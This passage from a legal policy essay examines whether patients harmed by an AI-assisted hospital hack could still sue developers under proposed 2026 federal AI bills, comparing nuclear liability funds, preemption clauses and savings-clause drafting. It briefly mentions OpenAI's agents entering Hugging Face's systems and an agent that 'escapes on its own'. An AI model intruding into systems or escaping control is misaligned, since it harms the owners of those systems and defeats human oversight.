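This safe harbour is attractive because a developer must pass an audit to earn protection. If officials never licensed an auditor, nobody would qualify and the patients could sue, so official delay would hurt the companies best placed to complain about it. The weakness is that the developer usually pays the auditor. Audits also go out of date quickly. If an auditor approved the model in January and the developer gave it new tools in March, an attack in May would involve a product nobody had examined. A sensible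 safe harbour would cover only the version and hazards that the auditor tested, and would end once the developer learned that a safeguard was failing. Even then, a patient injured because the auditor made an honest mistake would get nothing unless a fund paid her.

#### The nuclear model

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 does provide money for victims of nuclear accidents. When Congress passed it, private insurers would cover a nuclear plant for only $60 million, far less than a serious accident might cost. Congress capped the industry's liability and promised $500 million of federal money on top of the insurance. The industry now pays for that additional coverage itself. Each plant site carries about $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country owes a share of the excess, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. The insurance covers whoever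 is liable, so victims collect from the same source whether the operator, a contractor or a valve maker was at fault.

A similar fund might treat the stroke patient better than negligence law does. It could cover a $1.2 billion attack in full, and Congress could let it pay without proof of carelessness. It might also pay when nobody could prove which developer's model the criminals had used, which would otherwise defeat her claim. Developers would also have a reason to watch each other, because they would all pay for an accident at one company.

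The cap weakens deterrence for the largest disasters. The precaution discussed earlier, which cut the chance of a $500 billion harm by one percentage point, was worth $0.5 billion to the developer. Under a $16 billion cap, it would be worth only $160 million to all the contributors combined. The cost would also be shared among fewer contributors, since there are more than 90 reactors but perhaps only half a dozen developers big enough to matter. Five developers would owe about $3 billion each, which smaller laboratories could not pay.

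Nuclear operators' liability cap also came with a regulator that licenses and inspects every plant. Several federal appeals courts treat the federal radiation limits as the duty of care in suits under the Price-Anderson Act. If an AI agency never set limits, judges would have to fall back on state negligence law. The vaccine scheme also depends on a licensing agency, so neither scheme is a precedent for limiting liability when the regulator does not act.

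### One question for each proposal

Suppose Congress enacted each of the current proposals and the responsible officials then did nothing. Could the hospital patients still sue for negligence?

| Proposal | Stage | Would the claim survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Yes; the draft preserves common-law remedies by name |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced July 2026 | Very probably for safeguards and release; less surely for failure to warn |
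| SAFE AI Act | Outline, November 2026 | Probably, but there is no bill text yet |
| White House framework | Recommendations, March 2026 | In doubt if a criminal used the model |
| Trump America AI Act | Discussion draft, March 2026 | Probably |
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced September 2025 | Probably, with a new federal claim beside it |
| CLAIM Act | Draft, October 2026 | Yes; its purpose is to make suits easier |

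Congress had enacted none of these by 5 December 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Their wording will still matter, because drafters tend to copy earlier bills.

### The Great American AI Act

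Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, negotiated this draft. Its preemption section, as it appears in Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The Great American AI Act* (2026), would stop states from enforcing "any law or regulation specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The bar and the draft's system of licensed auditors would both expire after three years.

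Lawyers disagree about what "specifically regulating" means in the draft. Bullock notes that the phrase appears in no existing preemption statute, and expects judges to ask what a state law does rather than what it names. On that reading, the draft would preempt a state law that companies could obey only by changing how they develop models. Neil Chilson replies in Out of Control that Bullock keeps leaving out the word "model". Building an application on a model counts as deployment under the draft, and most state AI laws concern applications.

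The patients' claims involve both development and deployment. An identity check controls who gets access to a finished model, so it looks like deployment. Training a model to refuse hacking requests is development. Deciding before release that the model is safe enough is also development, because the draft's definition of development includes that decision. If tort duties counted as "law", Bullock's reading would put the claims about weak refusals and careless release at risk.

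Under the draft, nothing in the section "abridges or alters any remedy existing under the common law of any State". Negligence is a common-law remedy, so the stroke patient could sue whether CAISI, which would run the federal scheme, wrote excellent rules or none. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office also lists common-law remedies among the things the draft expressly does not preempt. In states such as New Jersey and Ohio, where a statute now governs most product liability suits, the draft's protection for laws "of general applicability" would preserve those suits.

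A developer could still look for gaps. Because the sentence begins "Nothing in this section", it does not limit what CAISI's rules under other sections might displace by implication. Honda won that way in *Geier* despite a savings clause. But if CAISI had done nothing, the developer would have no rule to rely on. The developer might also argue that by writing "existing", Congress froze the common law on the day it passed the Act, so a court could not later extend strict liability to AI. I expect most judges would reject that argument, since common law develops by its nature.

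New liability statutes are more exposed to preemption. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has published a model state bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for all catastrophic harm their models cause. Developers that release a model's weights would also remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophic harm from derivative models. This statute would single out AI developers and would not be common law, so neither protection clearly covers it. Its defenders would have to argue that it regulates the harm that follows deployment, not development. The institute's second model bill would declare frontier models to be products under the state's ordinary product liability law. That bill combines a general law with a definition aimed at frontier models, and it is hard to predict which feature a court would find decisive.

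### Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, H.R. 9925, has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and the U.S. House of Representatives referred it to two committees on 23 July. It replaces the phrase that Bullock and Chilson disputed. In the text from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), section 9 would stop states from making or applying any rule, including any "other requirement", that places "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning the disclosure of information about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or the reporting of safety incidents to government.

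Most of the patients' case falls outside all three. A duty to check users' identities, keep monitoring software working or hold back a dangerous model does not require anyone to disclose, audit or report anything. Claims based on these duties would survive even if section 9 had no exceptions, and the regulator's inaction would not affect them.

The failure-to-warn claim, by contrast, could fall within the disclosure area, which covers what a developer tells any state, "member of the public, or other person" about a model's capabilities, if the disclosure relates to assessing, communicating or reducing catastrophic risk. A private warning to hospitals that the model can break into their networks could be covered. Courts usually read "requirement" to include tort duties, and in *Riegel* the Supreme Court rejected the argument that a clause about one kind of product does not cover duties that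 apply to every product.

The patients have a good argument that the plaintiffs in *Riegel* lacked. Section 9 preserves "generally applicable laws" and other requirements that "do not target artificial intelligence developers", and the duty to warn of known dangers applies to ladder makers and drug companies alike. That duty is also hardly "new". A developer would argue, however, that the first court ruling requiring AI companies to alert hospitals creates a new obligation aimed at those companies.

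Section 9 omits the June draft's sentence about common-law remedies, which would have settled that argument. LawAI reports very little agreement among experts on what "generally applicable" means, beyond the core idea that the law does not single out AI. A developer could argue from the omission that Congress considered protecting common-law claims and decided against it. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the clause as aimed at the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws. That should persuade a judge who considers legislative history, and a judge who doesn't would probably give the omission little weight too.

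The warning claim would probably survive, but it is the only claim that a developer would have a reasonable argument for barring under either bill. As with the thresholds for catastrophic risk discussed earlier, the argument gets stronger as the danger grows, because a warning about a hazard that could cause $2 billion of damage concerns catastrophic risk, while a warning about one that could never cause more than $20 million does not.

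In one respect, the July bill leaves states more freedom than the June draft. A strict liability statute like the Future of Life Institute's does not concern disclosure, auditing or reporting, so section 9 would not apply to it even though it targets developers.

### What the FRONTIER Act does when officials do nothing

The bill creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who has 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and rules for licensing independent verification organisations, the private bodies that would assess the largest developers. Section 9 takes effect without waiting for any of this. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that preemption begins at once and has no expiry date, while the verification market will take years to set up.

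The bill's text supports the complaint. A very large developer must hire a verification organisation within a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with room for a client. If the Under Secretary never licenses any, that duty never begins, yet Illinois could not enforce its own audit requirement. Developers would still have to publish frameworks and commission yearly compliance audits, because the bill imposes those duties directly. But those audits would check whether a company kept its promises, and would not replace the verification organisation's judgement of whether the promises were good enough.

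Under this bill, regulatory inaction would therefore remove some state regulation but leave the negligence claim in place. That claim would become more important because only the courts would be judging whether the developer's safeguards were adequate.

If verification did begin, section 5 would bar suits under federal or state law against a licensed organisation over losses from a catastrophic risk in a model it had assessed. The one exception is a federal claim for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. The claimant would need clear and convincing evidence, could not obtain documents until the court had ruled on a motion to dismiss, and would lose automatically if the organisation had met its obligations and followed the Under Secretary's guidance.

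Developers do not get this immunity, which helps the patients. Congress knows how to protect a company from suit when it wants to, so a judge would hesitate to read the same protection for developers into the bill's silence. But the immunity could still cost the patients money, because some states let a jury assign part of the blame to someone the plaintiff cannot sue. If jurors blamed a careless verifier for 30 per cent of a patient's loss, she might recover only the other 70 per cent from the developer.

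#### Could the lack of an emergency order count as clearance?

Section 8 lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verification organisation that finds such a risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. If the Secretary received a referral but issued no order, and criminals used the model against the hospitals six weeks later, the developer would say that the official with power to stop the model had considered this danger and left the model on the market.

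That plea should fail. The Secretary "may" issue an order but has no duty to decide on a referral, explain a refusal or publish anything when no order follows. The Secretary might have thought the danger real but not imminent, or serious but below $1 billion, or might not have read the referral. This is a power never used or, at most, an unexplained refusal, and *Sprietsma* required considerably more. The plea could also harm the developer, because the referral would be strong evidence that an expert had found its safeguards failing. The bill exempts the referral from freedom-of-information requests, but a court could still order the developer to hand over its copy.

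The end of an order is a closer case. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, and a final one lasts 90 days unless the Secretary renews it. The expiry of an order alone proves little, although the Secretary must tell congressional committees why it ended. When the Secretary rescinds an order, the bill requires the Secretary to publish a written determination with reasons, redacted where needed. The order can also specify safeguards that would remove the danger.

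The Secretary might suspend a model's hacking abilities, tell the developer to add a particular filter, and rescind the order once the filter works. If a jury later found that the developer should also have checked users' identities, the developer could cite a published federal decision about its own model, which no AI company can do today. I think the patients would still usually win, because the Secretary would have found only that the risk was no longer imminent and catastrophic, and a carelessly designed model can pass that test. The developer would have a stronger defense if the Secretary had considered identity checks and explained that they would make matters worse.

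Section 8 is also the "exclusive means" of restricting a model on these grounds, which would prevent another improvised export order like the one against Fable 5. The clause binds federal departments and officials, including the president, but does not mention states or courts. That weakens the argument a developer might make that a verdict intrudes on this exclusive power.

### The other proposals

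Trahan proposed revisions to the FRONTIER Act on 19 November, so its wording may change before the House votes. On the same day, three other members published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports and create civil penalties and emergency powers. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" that would let states adopt stronger protections (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, also wants room for state safeguards.

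A federal floor would help the patients because a state could fill any gap the regulator left. But the announcement does not mention tort claims, and the bill's text has not been published. A clause that let states "adopt stronger protections" would clearly save a state statute, but a developer might argue that a jury verdict is not something a state adopts. Adding a sentence that expressly preserves tort claims would prevent that argument.

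Senate negotiations over a federal duty of care for developers have stalled. The effect of such a duty on the patients would depend less on what it required than on who could enforce it. Injured people would gain a second claim if they could sue under it, but they would have to rely on an agency if only the agency could enforce it and the law also barred state duties.

The White House framework comes closest to that result. It would leave AI without a dedicated regulator, so regulatory inaction is intended. Its exception for generally applicable laws would otherwise preserve negligence claims, but its ban on penalising developers for other people's crimes might defeat some of them. Hugging Face would have a much easier case under this language than the stroke patient, because OpenAI's agents entered its systems without any criminal's help.

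Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft, contains provisions favourable to plaintiffs. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* finds that its general savings clause may leave many state AI laws standing, despite the stated aim of one federal rulebook. An earlier version of the proposal expressly preserved the common law. The draft would also repeal Section 230 two years after enactment, which would remove the defence that OpenAI raised in *Raine*.

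The AI LEAD Act, introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let people sue developers in federal court for defective design, failure to warn, breach of express warranty and strict liability, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). People could bring these claims even if no regulator had made a rule. A company that only deployed the system could ask to leave the case if the developer was available and solvent.

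Trahan released a draft of her CLAIM Act, which addresses harm by AI agents, on 7 October. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The stroke patient is a third party, but criminals directed the attack on her hospital, so the draft may fit an agent that escapes on its own better than it fits her case. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* notes that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a separate framework for catastrophic risks the same day. Trahan sponsors both the FRONTIER Act and a bill to encourage suits, which suggests that she does not read section 9 as barring them. A court could not rely on that inference, which is a reason to state in the text that section 9 does not bar suits.

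### Drafting choices that would settle the matter

Congress has dealt with an idle regulator before. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972, the "failure of the Commission to take any action" on a product's safety is not admissible in a state injury suit. A manufacturer cannot tell the jury that the Consumer Product Safety Commission saw no need for a rule. The provision concerns evidence, not preemption, and a lawyer can argue that a considered refusal is something more than a failure to act. An AI statute should cover both points, perhaps like this:

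> A failure, delay or refusal to act under this Act does not preempt or limit a claim under state law for injury, death or loss of property, and is not admissible as a defence to one. A failure, delay or refusal to act includes a decision not to issue a rule or order, the withdrawal of a proposal, and the expiry of an order.

Without the word "refusal", the clause would leave open the dispute over whether officials had decided not to regulate or had merely failed to. But including it means that even a carefully reasoned federal finding that identity checks do more harm than good would have no effect on the stroke patient's claim. That may go too far, because it would discard the expertise that Sharkey wants courts to use. Congress could instead leave out "refusal" and add an exception for a final decision, made after public notice and comment, that names the hazard and the safeguard and says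 that no state may require that safeguard. A developer would then know what it had to show, and a secret conclusion or an official's letter would never be enough.

The savings clause should name the claims it protects, and the 2016 chemicals law is the best model. That law preserves suits for personal injury based on "negligence, strict liability, products liability, failure to warn" and other theories, and its protection applies to everything in the statute and to the EPA's rules and evaluations under it. An AI bill with similar language would not depend on what "generally applicable" means. It would also close the gap that "Nothing in this section" leaves in the June draft, and the one that *Geier* opened. The Congressional Research Service describes Congress's purpose as the "ultimate touchstone" in both express and implied preemption, so a sentence disclaiming both would leave little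 room to argue that Congress intended to preempt these claims.

The smallest fix to the FRONTIER Act would be to restore the June draft's sentence on common-law remedies and state that a duty to warn people at risk is not a disclosure obligation under section 9. The bill could also delay the bar on state audit laws until the Under Secretary had licensed enough verification organisations to do the work. That would preserve the sponsors' bargain, since states would give up their own rules when the federal ones began to operate.
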